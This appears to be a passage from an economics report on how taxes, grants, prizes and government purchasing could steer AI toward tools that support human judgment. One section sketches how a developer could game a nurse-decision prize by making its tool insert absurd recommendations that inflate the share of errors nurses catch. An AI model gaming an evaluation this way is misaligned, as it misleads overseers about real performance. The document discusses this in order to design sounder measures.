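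*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes several US proposals, most of which mainly aim to raise money. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, and put the proceeds in a public fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental protection, financed by technology companies. If AI companies believed that a tax on their existing stock would never be repeated, it would give them little reason to change their products, which is an advantage when the goal is to raise money but a drawback when it is to steer AI development.

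Some AI companies have also supported higher taxes. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as expecting taxes "maybe specifically on the AI companies", and OpenAI has suggested relying more on taxes on capital gains and corporate income. But a tax on AI profits might at first raise too little to compensate the workers whom AI replaces. In the paper's model of an AI monopoly, profits initially grow more slowly than these workers' losses, so the government also has to tax workers who benefit from AI. Later, the profits are large enough to compensate everyone.

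Bill Gates proposed taxing robots that take people's jobs to replace the lost tax on wages. Rebelo and colleagues reply that automation increases total tax revenue in their model, so there is no shortfall to make up. They instead justify a robot tax by its effect on relative wages.

Redirecting invention depends on the relative cost of different workers as well as the overall tax on labor. Low-skill and high-skill wages had opposite effects on automation patents, so a payroll tax cut for everyone might barely change what machine makers invented. A cut for low-paid workers would probably discourage automation more. Discouraging AI that replaces professionals might require a cut aimed at those professionals, which would mostly benefit people who are already well paid.

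Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to let companies choose between inventing ways to automate tasks and creating new tasks for people. In this version, the government may need to redirect invention even when it taxes labor and capital at the best rates. Correcting the tax code would therefore remove one bias toward automation, but developers might still build too little AI that complements people.

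### Charging for tokens or computing

Economists have suggested taxing AI by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Tokens are easy to count, but it is hard to tell from their number whether a person or the model makes a decision.

Suppose an insurance assessor takes 20 minutes to decide a claim alone, which costs $10. With an AI assistant that summarizes the file and answers her questions, she takes 10 minutes, which costs $5. Another AI system decides the claim by itself. The assistant writes 5,000 tokens per claim and the automated system writes 500. Assume both cost almost nothing before tax. The government taxes AI output at $1 per 1,000 tokens.

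| Who decides the claim | Cost before the charge | Cost after the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor alone | $10 | $10 |
| Assessor with an AI assistant | $5 | $10 |
| Automated system | Almost nothing | $0.50 |

The tax eliminates the saving from the assistant and leaves the automated system far cheaper than either alternative. But the tax depends on the amount of text, and some automated systems write long chains of reasoning before they decide, so with different numbers it could favor the assistant.

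A tax on computing has a similar problem. A developer may sell the same general-purpose model to hospitals that want advice for their doctors and to insurers that want automatic decisions, so taxing the computing used to train it raises the cost of both products. The tax could slow AI development or fund public services, but if it cut the profit from both products by the same percentage, it would not encourage developers to favor advice over automation.

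The government could try to exempt AI that leaves the decision with a person. In his comment on the automation tax, Lawrence Katz doubted that tax authorities could tell how each investment affects each task, especially within a category as broad as software. Zwick expected companies to find ways around the tax. After bonus depreciation began, consultants built a business relabeling parts of buildings as qualifying equipment. Similarly, an insurer could claim the exemption by hiring someone to approve an AI system's decisions in batches, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did with its software.

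Governments can cut the tax on labor without having to classify AI products. But the cut makes all employees cheaper, including both the mechanic who follows the Automator's instructions and the technician who weighs the Assistant's advice. It therefore gives employers a reason to keep people, but not necessarily to let them use their own judgment.

### What governments have enacted

Few governments have adopted taxes aimed at AI or automation. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to the electricity that data centers use. The tax gives data center owners a reason to save power or to build in another state, but it can't distinguish between AI that advises people and AI that replaces them, because it is based on electricity use.

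South Korea's "robot tax", announced in 2017, was a cut in a tax credit for companies that invested in automation equipment. If a credit falls from 3 to 1 percent, a $100,000 machine costs $99,000 after the credit instead of $97,000. A change of this size would deter only investments that were barely worthwhile. Cutting an existing credit is easier to administer than a new tax, because companies already have to show that their equipment qualifies.

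Faivre and Cen cite one evaluation suggesting that the Korean policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. This is some evidence that a modest change in the tax treatment of machines can affect employment. It does not show whether Korean companies began to invent different machines. The credit was for automation equipment, which is easier to identify than AI software that replaces someone's judgment.

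## Research grants, tax credits and prizes

Taxes on labor and machines affect invention indirectly, by changing what a finished product can earn. A government can also pay for the research itself. Researchers receive a grant before the work begins and keep it even if the project produces nothing useful, whereas a prize or a higher price rewards only something that works. Grants therefore suit people who have ideas but no money, and discoveries that are hard to sell, such as a testing method that anyone can copy. But the funder has to choose among proposals before anyone knows which will succeed.

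A general research tax credit avoids that choice. With a 10 percent credit, a company that spends $100 million on research pays $10 million less tax, whatever the research is about. Suppose a developer has six possible projects that cost $100 million each. Three would automate decisions and bring in $130 million, $98 million and $93 million. The other three would help people decide and bring in $96 million, $85 million and $70 million. Without the credit, only the first automation project is profitable. The credit cuts the cost of each project to $90 million, so the developer funds all three automation projects and one of the others. The amount of research quadruples, but the developer still chooses projects by profit.

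A 20 percent tax credit limited to tools that help people decide would change that order. The developer would then pursue one automation project and two projects that help people decide. But the tax authority would have to classify each project, which is as hard as classifying AI products.

Many economists would be satisfied with the general tax credit. As Acemoglu describes their view, government should support research overall and let the market pick the subjects, because official attempts at "picking winners" have often failed. The evidence he cites is mixed. Support for broad sectors, such as heavy and chemical industries in South Korea, raised productivity, but recent Chinese industrial policy did not.

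### What it costs to move a scientist

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research mainly through proposals for almost any project scientists choose and through requests for applications, which set money aside for a particular subject. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these requests to measure how much money it takes to change what scientists study. He compared each request with each scientist's earlier work, then looked at who applied. Large sums also attract rivals, which makes applying less worthwhile. Ignoring this would have made scientists seem less interested in money than they were, so he estimated how much competition each scientist would expect.

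Closeness to a scientist's past work mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity to a request had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), put the elasticity at about 0.1, so 10 percent more expected funding changes the similarity of the work a scientist will take on by only about 1 percent. According to the abstract of his 2018 draft, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which he calls "a qualitatively small difference", took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract says only that small changes require substantial funding.

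Even so, Myers found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants were productive enough that their output might more than make up for the extra cost. He also reports in his slides that the change of direction persisted. His own later account is more reliable than an earlier summary by ACSH, a science advocacy group, according to which many researchers returned to their main interests when the award ended.

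These results fit the earlier evidence that few energy inventors switched fields. They suggest that a funder who wants more AI that complements human judgment should fund researchers who already study how people use software, or students who have not yet specialized. However, AI researchers may change subject more easily than biomedical scientists do.

### Whether companies build on public research

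Public money could also displace private research, an effect economists call crowding out. For example, a company that was already going to study a disease might spend less on it if a university received a grant to study the same disease.

The effect of public research grants on private innovation is hard to test because governments tend to fund promising fields, which companies would enter anyway. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, identified an element of chance in the funding rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 180 committees, each covering an area of science, score the applications. The NIH converts the scores into rankings within each committee, and 27 institutes and centers, most of them organized around diseases or parts of the body, fund the applications they receive in order of rank until their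 budgets run out. Whether a borderline application gets funded therefore depends partly on which others happen to compete with it that year.

Suppose ten applications on cell signaling in cancer fall close to the cutoff. On average, five would get funding. If seven do, the field gets two more grants than expected, worth about $3.2 million at the average grant size of $1.6 million. Azoulay and colleagues measured these windfalls for each combination of disease, science and year, then counted the patents that companies later filed in related areas.

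An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to 2.7 more company patents, or about one for every two or three grants. The standard error is 1.4, so the true number could be anywhere from about zero to five. Simpler comparisons that did not rely on windfalls gave slightly higher and much more precise estimates. If public money had fully crowded out private research, total patenting would not have risen. It rose by at least as much as the number of new patents that directly cited NIH-funded work, about 2.3. Some crowding out could still have occurred if other benefits, such as companies hiring researchers trained on NIH grants, outweighed it. According to Myers's slides, companies did not cut patenting in other areas to make room.

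Half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address. This is good for medicine as a whole, but it means that a funder who chooses the subject of research has much less control over how it is used. The windfalls also went to applications that scientists had already written, so the study measures what companies do with extra research in a field but does not show whether the prospect of money draws scientists to that field.

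### What remained after the war

The largest sudden increase in US research funding came during the Second World War. In 1941 the government created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities for work on military problems such as radar. It spent about $7.4 billion in 2020 dollars and more than doubled the government's previous spending on scientific research.

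The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat matched the contracts to patent records. They compared technologies that OSRD had funded heavily with others, and the United States with its allies. The NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020) reports that by 1970, US patenting in the technologies OSRD had concentrated on was more than 50 percent higher than in Britain and France. In the places that received most of the money, patenting rose sharply during the war, fell back to its earlier rate when the war ended, and then grew for a long period. An evaluation in the late 1940s would probably have concluded that the program had no lasting effect.

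In an interview for the American Economic Association's *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024), Gross gives the example of Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the main radar laboratory. Annual patenting there roughly doubled during the war, returned to normal and then rose again, while patenting in other Massachusetts counties stayed fairly stable. Microwave radar was so new that there was little existing expertise to compete with.

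This is the best evidence that a temporary program can permanently redirect invention, which in theory happens only when path dependence is strong. But OSRD did much more than fund research. Its staff worked with military officers to identify problems, introduced researchers to each other and helped get results into production. Universities and federally funded research centers later grew up in the same places, so further public money may explain part of the growth. The effect was also concentrated in counties that already patented heavily in these technologies, and Sampat warns that such programs can widen regional inequality. He and Gross are cautious about applying their findings to the present.

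Their comparison does not directly test for crowding out. The war presumably took some scientists away from civilian projects, and nobody knows what they would have invented instead.

### Letting companies propose the subject

A government that wants to steer research must decide how precisely to say what it wants. The US Air Force's small-business research program traditionally invited bids on narrow topics, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In May 2018 it added an "Open" competition, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

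Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Opening up Military Innovation*. Three evaluators scored each application, and the budget determined the cutoff. Companies just above the cutoff should closely resemble those just below it, so later differences between them are probably due to the award. The main sample contained 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award.

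| Outcome for the company | Effect of winning an Open award |
|---|---|
| Later military contract outside the program | 11.4 percentage points more likely |
| Venture capital investment | 12 points more likely |
| A new patent | 8.9 points more likely |
| A patent that draws on an unusually wide range of fields | 7 points more likely |

Winning a traditional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, even though it was worth about $150,000, compared with about $50,000 for an Open award. It did make a company more likely to win further awards from the same kind of program. Some companies live on such awards without ever selling much to the military or anyone else.

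Open awards attracted younger companies, but differences between the companies can explain only part of the awards' greater success. Among 507 companies that had applied to the traditional program before applying to the Open one, Howell and colleagues found that winning an Open award still raised the chance of a later military contract by about 15 percentage points. Within the traditional program, awards on loosely worded topics also led to more patents than awards on tightly worded ones.

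The rise in venture capital suggests that Open awards drew in private money instead of displacing it. A startup with an Open award could show investors that a very large customer was interested. Traditional awards had no positive effect on these outcomes between 2003 and 2016 either, so Open awards had not taken the best projects from the traditional program.

The Open program worked partly because companies adapted products they were already developing for private customers, so it tended to support the direction the market was already taking. That is a drawback for anyone who wants to steer AI, because an open competition for "useful AI" would probably attract many proposals for automation. A funder could compromise by specifying the result and leaving the design open. For example, it might ask for anything that helps a nurse decide which patients need a specialist, provided that the nurse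 still makes the decision. Applicants could then propose a chatbot, a checklist or a training program.

The Air Force's approach has spread. By the end of 2022, seven of the 11 federal agencies with small-business research programs had open topics, and the National Science Foundation used them for all its awards. Congress required every part of the Defense Department with such a program to offer at least one open topic a year. A company with a tool for human control of AI can therefore apply for public money without waiting for an agency to request it, although a company that automates decisions can apply on the same terms.

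### Three billion dollars a year

The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research and development between 2022 and 2024, which Acemoglu and colleagues call "surely enough money to move the needle". Over three years, that is roughly what the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) spent during the Second World War, adjusted for inflation. But OSRD was a dominant funder in several young fields, whereas companies now do most of the research on the most advanced AI and spend many times more than the government. Industry also hired close to 70 percent of new US AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004.

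Suppose the government devoted a tenth of its AI research money, $300 million a year, to tools that complement human judgment. If companies spent $100 billion a year on AI, this would add 0.3 percent to the total, which would hardly affect the general direction of the industry. But if a neglected subject received only $100 million a year from all sources, the same sum would quadruple its funding. At the price in Myers's draft, $300 million would also be enough to move about 300 established scientists a short distance from their current subjects. (AI researchers' salaries could make the real number smaller.)

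Public money should therefore matter most for work that companies have little reason to fund, such as developing tests of how well people decide with AI advice. A developer that paid for a careful trial with doctors would bear the whole cost, while its rivals could use the method for free. Most AI tests score a model working alone, so a model can climb the rankings without helping anyone decide better. A respected test of people working with AI would give researchers a different score to compete for. That would address one of the possible market failures, the prestige that AI researchers attach to matching human performance.

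Grants could also fund research into why some people decide better with AI advice and others decide worse. Interface studies could test, for example, whether people think harder when they have to record their own view before seeing the system's advice. The findings would be useful in many products, so no single company could capture their full value.

Some tools have too few customers to attract much investment. Acemoglu and colleagues discuss the example of decision support for patent examiners. Each country usually has one patent office, so even an excellent product might have only a few dozen possible buyers. Software for every office worker has a far larger market, so its developers hardly need grants.

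Datasets are riskier to fund. Suppose a public agency pays experienced radiologists to record how they reach a conclusion on 50,000 difficult scans. One developer could use the recordings to build a tool that points out what a less experienced radiologist has missed, while another could train a system to read the scans without a radiologist. Azoulay and colleagues found spillovers between diseases, and similar spillovers could occur between AI that complements people and AI that replaces them. The agency could release the recordings only for testing, but it might struggle to detect a developer that trained on them anyway.

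Grant-funded projects also compete for a limited number of skilled people. If new money mainly raises AI researchers' pay, or pays a university laboratory to build what a company was about to release, useful research will increase by less than the budget. NIH grants seem to have avoided this, but they mostly pay for basic research, which companies can build on without duplicating it. A grant for a finished product, such as an AI legal research assistant, would be more likely to displace private spending.

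### Scoring a person and a tool together

Prizes let a funder reward a result without choosing who will achieve it. Acemoglu and colleagues propose prizes modeled on the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, a US military research agency. They point out that China makes the companies it subsidizes compete fiercely and that most eventually fail. They doubt that the US political system could tolerate so many public failures. Prizes reduce this problem because the losers have spent their own money, but this also discourages small laboratories that cannot afford to lose.

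Deciding what to measure is harder. Imagine a $20 million prize for the best tool to help nurses decide which patients to refer to a specialist. Nurses working alone get 20 cases in 100 wrong. If the judges tested each tool alone, they would reward the best replacement for a nurse, so they have to test nurses using the tools. Suppose the two finalists perform as follows.

| | Errors by the tool alone | Tool's errors that nurses catch | Correct advice that nurses wrongly reject | Final errors |
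|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 8 in 100 | 10 percent | About 1 | 8 in 100 |
| Tool B | 15 in 100 | 60 percent | 5 | 11 in 100 |

Tool A wins if the judges count only final errors. Nurses using it accept nearly everything it recommends, so they keep formal authority but contribute almost nothing. Nurses using Tool B exercise real judgment and still make far fewer mistakes than they would alone, but three more patients in 100 get the wrong decision than with Tool A. A funder that wants tools to complement judgment has to give some weight to the share of errors that nurses catch, and say publicly how many extra mistakes it will accept in return.

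Tool A's developer could then exploit the new measure by programming the tool to add ten absurd recommendations to every 100 cases, such as sending a patient with a paper cut to a heart surgeon. Nurses would reject all ten, so they would catch about 11 of the tool's 18 errors, or 60 percent, which matches Tool B. The final error rate would stay at 8 in 100, and the nurses would be no better at spotting a plausible mistake.

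The judges could prevent this by planting the same plausible errors in every tool's advice and counting only those errors. But a developer might design the screen so that planted advice visibly clashed with the tool's own explanation, which would make the errors easy to spot in the contest but not in ordinary use. Measuring how long nurses spend on each case would not help much either, since a developer could disable the "approve" button for 30 seconds.

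Developers could also choose unusually capable nurses, so the judges would need to recruit the nurses themselves and assign them to tools at random. Even then, people tend to pay closer attention when they know they are being tested than on a busy day at work. The funder could withhold half the prize for a year and pay it only if nurses in working clinics still caught the tool's mistakes. That would require clinics willing to use the winning tool, and a prize alone gives them no reason to buy it.

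## Government purchasing and guaranteed demand

Governments can also steer invention through what they buy and the conditions they write into the contracts, which economists call procurement. They pay for hospitals, schools, police forces and armies, and as buyers they can enlarge the market for a product, require certain features, or give the supplier data and experience it could not get elsewhere. For example, a health service that wanted a better referral tool for nurses could promise to buy 10,000 licenses, require that the tool leave each referral decision to the nurse, or let the developer learn from ten years of referral records.

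### Market size and new medicines

The effect of market size on invention is hard to measure because good products create their own markets. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using changes in the age of the US population. They measured how much people of each age spent on each category of drug, held that pattern fixed, and calculated how the market for each category would have changed as age groups grew, shrank or became richer. Suppose people in their fifties account for 60 percent of spending on one category. If their total income grows by 10 percent and everyone else's stays the same, the potential market grows by 6 percent. As the baby boomers aged, markets for young people's drugs shrank and markets for middle-aged people's drugs grew, for reasons unrelated to pharmaceutical science.

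When the potential market for a drug category was 1 percent larger, about 4 percent more new nongeneric drugs reached the US market. For drugs with an active ingredient never sold there before, the increase was 4 to 6 percent. Other data suggested that a 1 percent increase in the potential market went with about a 4 percent increase in actual sales, which helps explain why these effects look implausibly large. The number of new drugs therefore rose roughly in proportion to actual sales. Acemoglu and Linn caution that the additional drugs may have been less useful than the average one.

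A later study of drug launches worldwide, *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, found a much smaller response. It used countries' national incomes and deaths from the relevant diseases to isolate changes in market size that new drugs had not caused. A 10 percent larger market led to only 2.5 percent more new treatments. The two studies measure market size differently, so their results are not strictly comparable, but the gap matters for policy because doubling the market would double the number of new products if invention grew in proportion, and add only about 19 percent at the later study's elasticity of 0.25.

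Drug companies also have to plan far ahead, because 10 to 15 years typically pass between research and regulatory approval. Acemoglu and Linn found that the introduction of drugs with new active ingredients responded to the market's current size and to its size five years later, which suggests that companies anticipate demand 10 to 20 years in advance. They can predict the number of 60-year-olds that far ahead much more easily than a government's budget.

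Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied demand created by policy. In 1986 the United States set up a fund to compensate people harmed by certain childhood vaccines, which reduced manufacturers' legal costs. In 1991 federal health officials recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, began to cover flu vaccines in full. Officials wanted more people to get existing vaccines, but the policies also made it more profitable to develop new ones. Finkelstein compared the six affected vaccines with vaccines against other diseases to separate the policies' effects from the general growth of vaccine research.

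Clinical trials of new vaccines against the affected diseases rose 2.5-fold, usually starting about a year after the policy. Each additional dollar of expected annual sales led companies to invest about 6 cents more a year. More new vaccines also seem to have eventually won approval.

But Finkelstein found no increase in animal testing or in patents, which come earlier in the research process, though her data on these stages were less reliable and she could have missed a small effect. In an earlier version of the study, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, she described the response as the commercialization of existing technology. More trials also didn't generally mean better vaccines. For most of the diseases, she concluded that the additional investment was wasteful, because companies were mainly competing for each other's customers. In one case, however, the new research produced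 larger benefits than vaccinating more people with the old vaccine.

Something similar could happen if public insurers started paying for AI that advises radiologists. A dozen companies might quickly release nearly identical tools based on models they already had. More AI that complements human judgment would be on the market, but radiologists would not necessarily make better decisions.

### Promising to buy before the product exists

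A promise of future demand works only if developers believe it. A government may offer a good price for a new vaccine, but once a company has spent its research money, the government may be tempted to pay little more than the cost of production. Finkelstein gives this as one reason companies might ignore current policy when they decide what to develop.

An advance market commitment is a contract designed to solve this problem. The economist Michael Kremer argued for using it to get vaccines developed for diseases of poor countries. Sponsors legally commit to pay a set price for a set number of doses that meet a standard, and in return the company agrees to supply later doses cheaply. Suppose a vaccine costs $300 million to develop and $2 a dose to make, and poor countries can pay $3 a dose. The company would have to sell 300 million doses to recover its development costs. If sponsors add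 $4 a dose for the first 60 million doses, the company earns $5 on each and recovers those costs from these doses alone. The sponsors pay $240 million, but only if the vaccine works and countries want it.

In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to guarantee demand for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. GSK and Pfizer, the first companies to take part, already had vaccines in late-stage development, so the program is better evidence that guaranteed demand can expand supply than that it can redirect invention.

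A health ministry could make a similar offer for AI, such as $20 for each of the first 5 million cases that nurses decide with an approved advisory tool. This would cost at most $100 million, and unlike a prize, it would pay only for tools that clinics actually used. But the ministry would have to set the standard in advance. An AI standard might reward an obsolete design after two years, whereas a vaccine standard can last ten because the disease changes slowly. If the ministry kept the right to change the standard, developers would again have reason to doubt the promise.

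### What Chinese police contracts did to facial recognition

The most direct evidence on government purchases of AI comes from China. Facial-recognition software learns from images of the same faces at many angles, and the Chinese police collect far more of these than private companies do. One 2018 police contract in Heilongjiang Province, for example, required a system that could store and analyze at least 30 million facial images. A firm that wins a police contract may be able to train its software on these images. It can then use the data or the trained software in commercial products, such as systems that track shoppers through a store.

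A police contract also brings money, prestige and political connections, any of which could help a firm develop more products. To isolate the effect of the data, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) compares firms that all had police contracts but probably received different amounts of data. It uses the number of high-resolution surveillance cameras per resident that local governments had bought in each area before the contract. A dense network films the same person many times, which makes the footage more useful for training. The paper classifies a contract as data-rich if the area was above the median and data-scarce if it was below.

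Researchers identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those firms' names. They measured the firms' output using an official register in which Chinese companies must record new software and major upgrades. To sort the software by intended customer, they labeled 13,000 products by hand and trained a neural network to classify the rest. They counted a product as commercial only if its description clearly referred to a commercial use. The main comparison covers 919 firms whose first government contract came from a public security agency. That contract was data-rich for 387 firms and data-scarce for 532.

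The method, known as triple differences, compares each firm's output before and after its first contract, removes changes that affected all firms in the same half-year, and then compares the two groups. Three years after the contract, firms with data-scarce contracts had released about 5.8 more commercial products than the method would otherwise predict, and firms with data-rich contracts about 7.7 more:

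effect of richer data = 7.7 − 5.8 = 1.9 products

This is an increase of about 20 percent over the number of commercial products firms had released before the contract. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.8 to 2.9 products. The effect was about 1.0 product after one year, fell to 0.8 after two and rose to 1.9 after three. Firms with data-rich contracts also released 2.9 more products for government customers, so serving the police did not prevent them from developing commercial software.

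Firms with data-rich contracts tended to be older and to have more capital, so they might have grown faster anyway. But before their first contracts, their output was not growing detectably faster than the other firms' output. The result held when Beraja and colleagues excluded contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, or from each firm's home province, where political connections would probably help most. It also held among subsidiaries whose parent company had already won a government contract and so had less reputation to gain from another. After data-rich contracts, firms also developed more software for storing and managing data, which suggests they learned from handling so much of it. But this learning did not seem to explain most of the increase in commercial products.

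The study still has important limitations. Beraja and colleagues used the number of cameras to infer how much data each firm received and did not observe the data directly. The neural network they used to classify customers agreed with human labels only about 72 percent of the time. They also counted products without directly measuring the quality of most of them, although firms with more products had higher market values. Access to government data could also entrench the firms that get it and discourage new competitors, and a comparison of contract holders would not detect this.

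In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied why police bought facial-recognition AI. They catalogued 9,267 episodes of political unrest between 2014 and 2020, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), police purchases of the software rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

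A growing local economy might lead to both protests and police spending, so the researchers also used the weather to isolate the effect of protests. On days when people protest elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether a particular city has protests too, but it has no obvious direct connection to the local police budget three months later. Unrest predicted from the weather also led to more purchases of the software, with an effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The purchases seem to have worked as intended, because the same kind of weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the software.

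Two years after a first contract from an area with above-average unrest, a firm had released around 10 more software products, an increase of 49 percent. This is much larger than the previous study's 1.9 products because it measures the effect of the whole contract, not just of richer data. The additional products included commercial ones, and firms became about three times as likely to begin exporting. Firms without contracts did not appear to lose out, so total innovation probably increased.

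Police forces that bought more of the software later hired fewer people and shifted toward more skilled desk jobs. The software may therefore have replaced some of the judgment of officers on the street while complementing that of analysts.

The two studies are strong evidence that government purchasing can steer AI development, including AI for private customers. But the direction depends on what the buyer wants, and the Chinese police wanted to identify people and prevent protests. A hospital authority could use the same influence to get better advice for its nurses, but if its main goal were to spend less on nurses, it would be more likely to get software that replaces their judgment.

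### Health records and payment for medical AI

A government can also create demand by paying other organizations to buy. The US HITECH Act of 2009 offered hospitals and doctors money to adopt electronic health records and later penalized those that did not. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10 percent to nearly all in less than a decade. Some hospitals would have switched anyway, so the law did not cause the whole increase, but adoption this fast is unusual in health care. A federal subsidy for internet connections in schools and libraries, which began in the 1990s, had a similar outcome. By 2021, 95 percent of US public school classrooms had Wi-Fi.

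The records program is a less encouraging precedent for improving judgment. To qualify for the money, doctors had to use certified software for listed tasks, such as prescribing electronically and reporting on the quality of care. Software could meet these requirements and still leave a doctor searching through pages of copied notes for the one fact they needed. A program that paid hospitals to install AI advisers could likewise make them widespread without improving doctors' decisions.

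Insurance payments can encourage software that advises doctors or software that does part of their work, and Medicare has paid for both. In 2020 it approved a temporary extra payment of up to $1,040 per use for software that detects signs of a stroke on a brain scan and alerts a specialist, who decides on the treatment. It also pays for software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and reports a result without a doctor reading the images.

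Suppose an insurer pays a clinic $60 per eye examination, whether a nurse or software reads the images. A nurse with an AI adviser costs the clinic $45 per patient, and an automated system costs $5. The clinic keeps $15 with the nurse and $55 with the automated system. To reverse that incentive, the insurer would have to pay more than $40 extra for examinations in which a nurse makes the decision. This could be worthwhile if nurses caught enough of the software's mistakes. But a clinic could also collect the extra payment by having a nurse approve each automated result in a few seconds.

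Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that Medicare and Medicaid (the public program for people with low incomes) could pay for care from nurse practitioners and other non-physician staff who use AI tools. This would give clinics a reason to employ people with clinical judgment as well as to buy software, but it would not guarantee that the staff used their judgment.

### How the US government buys AI

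Rules for buying AI can require human control directly. In April 2025, the White House budget office sent federal agencies a memo covering "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before using them, train their operators, and provide for human oversight and appeals, although senior officials can waive these requirements. The rules apply mainly to how agencies use AI, so a developer could comply by selling an ordinary automated system to an agency that assigns someone to supervise it.

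Under the other memo, which covers purchasing, agencies must stop contractors from training commercial AI on nonpublic government data without the agency's explicit consent. The restriction matters because this kind of data appears to have increased commercial output in China. An agency could use its consent to steer developers, for example by releasing records of difficult benefit decisions only to companies that build tools for the staff who make those decisions. But as with the recordings of radiologists' reasoning, the agency might struggle to stop those companies from later automating the same decisions.

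Governments also use contracts to pursue goals unrelated to human judgment. An executive order of July 2025 directed agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order shows that a government is willing to specify how a general-purpose model should behave.

The April 2025 memos do not apply to national security systems, where a dispute over contract conditions reached the courts in 2026. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that, in the disagreement that followed, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

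After months of negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, under two different laws. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), President Donald Trump also banned the company's products across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions:

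- **San Francisco, August 27.** US District Judge Rita Lin struck down one of the designations and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported.
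- **Washington, September 25.** A federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. This designation restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in their work for the Pentagon.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive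 branch.

Anthropic's condition on weapons would have kept a person involved in decisions to use force. The company argued that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon argued that such restrictions could endanger military operations, and the court's majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". A government can also reasonably object to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the government may carry out. But procurement will not produce a restriction the buyer does not want, and it may discourage developers from offering one.

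A developer could lose much more than the contract. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, at least ten times the value of its Pentagon contract. Even if Anthropic eventually wins, other developers may hesitate to ask for similar conditions.

Government purchases are a small part of the market for leading AI models. Anthropic's government contract had a ceiling of $200 million over two years. The company reported that its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year by August 2025, so the contract could have supplied about 2 percent of its revenue at that rate. This is only one contract, but it gives a sense of scale. A promise to buy slightly more or less would hardly change what such a company develops, though a threat to its other customers could.

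Public money matters far more to the organizations that use AI in health care and education.

| Market | Share of spending or revenue from US public money |
|---|---|
| Schools up to the end of high school | 92 percent |
| Health care | 43 percent |
| Colleges and universities | 39 percent |
| Anthropic, from its 2025 Pentagon contract | About 2 percent at most |

If 1 percent of government health spending went to AI that advises staff, the market would be about $21 billion a year. At Finkelstein's rate of 6 cents per dollar, that would attract about $1.3 billion a year in additional investment. That rate is for vaccines and could be very different for software. The government pays much of the bill, but individual hospitals and school districts usually choose the software, so the government would have to influence thousands of buyers through payment rules and grants.

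### A contract that pays for better human decisions

A requirement for "a human in the loop" is easy to write and easy to satisfy with a nominal reviewer. A contract could instead pay a supplier for improving the decisions that people make. A state agency that reviews applications for disability benefits might use a clause like this one:

> The reviewer shall record a provisional decision on each application before the system displays its recommendation. The reviewer may then keep or change that decision, and the reviewer's final decision shall stand. Each month, a panel appointed by the agency shall determine the correct outcome of 1,000 applications chosen at random. The agency shall pay the supplier $1,000 for each provisional error that the reviewer corrects, and deduct $1,000 for each correct provisional decision that the reviewer changes to an incorrect one.

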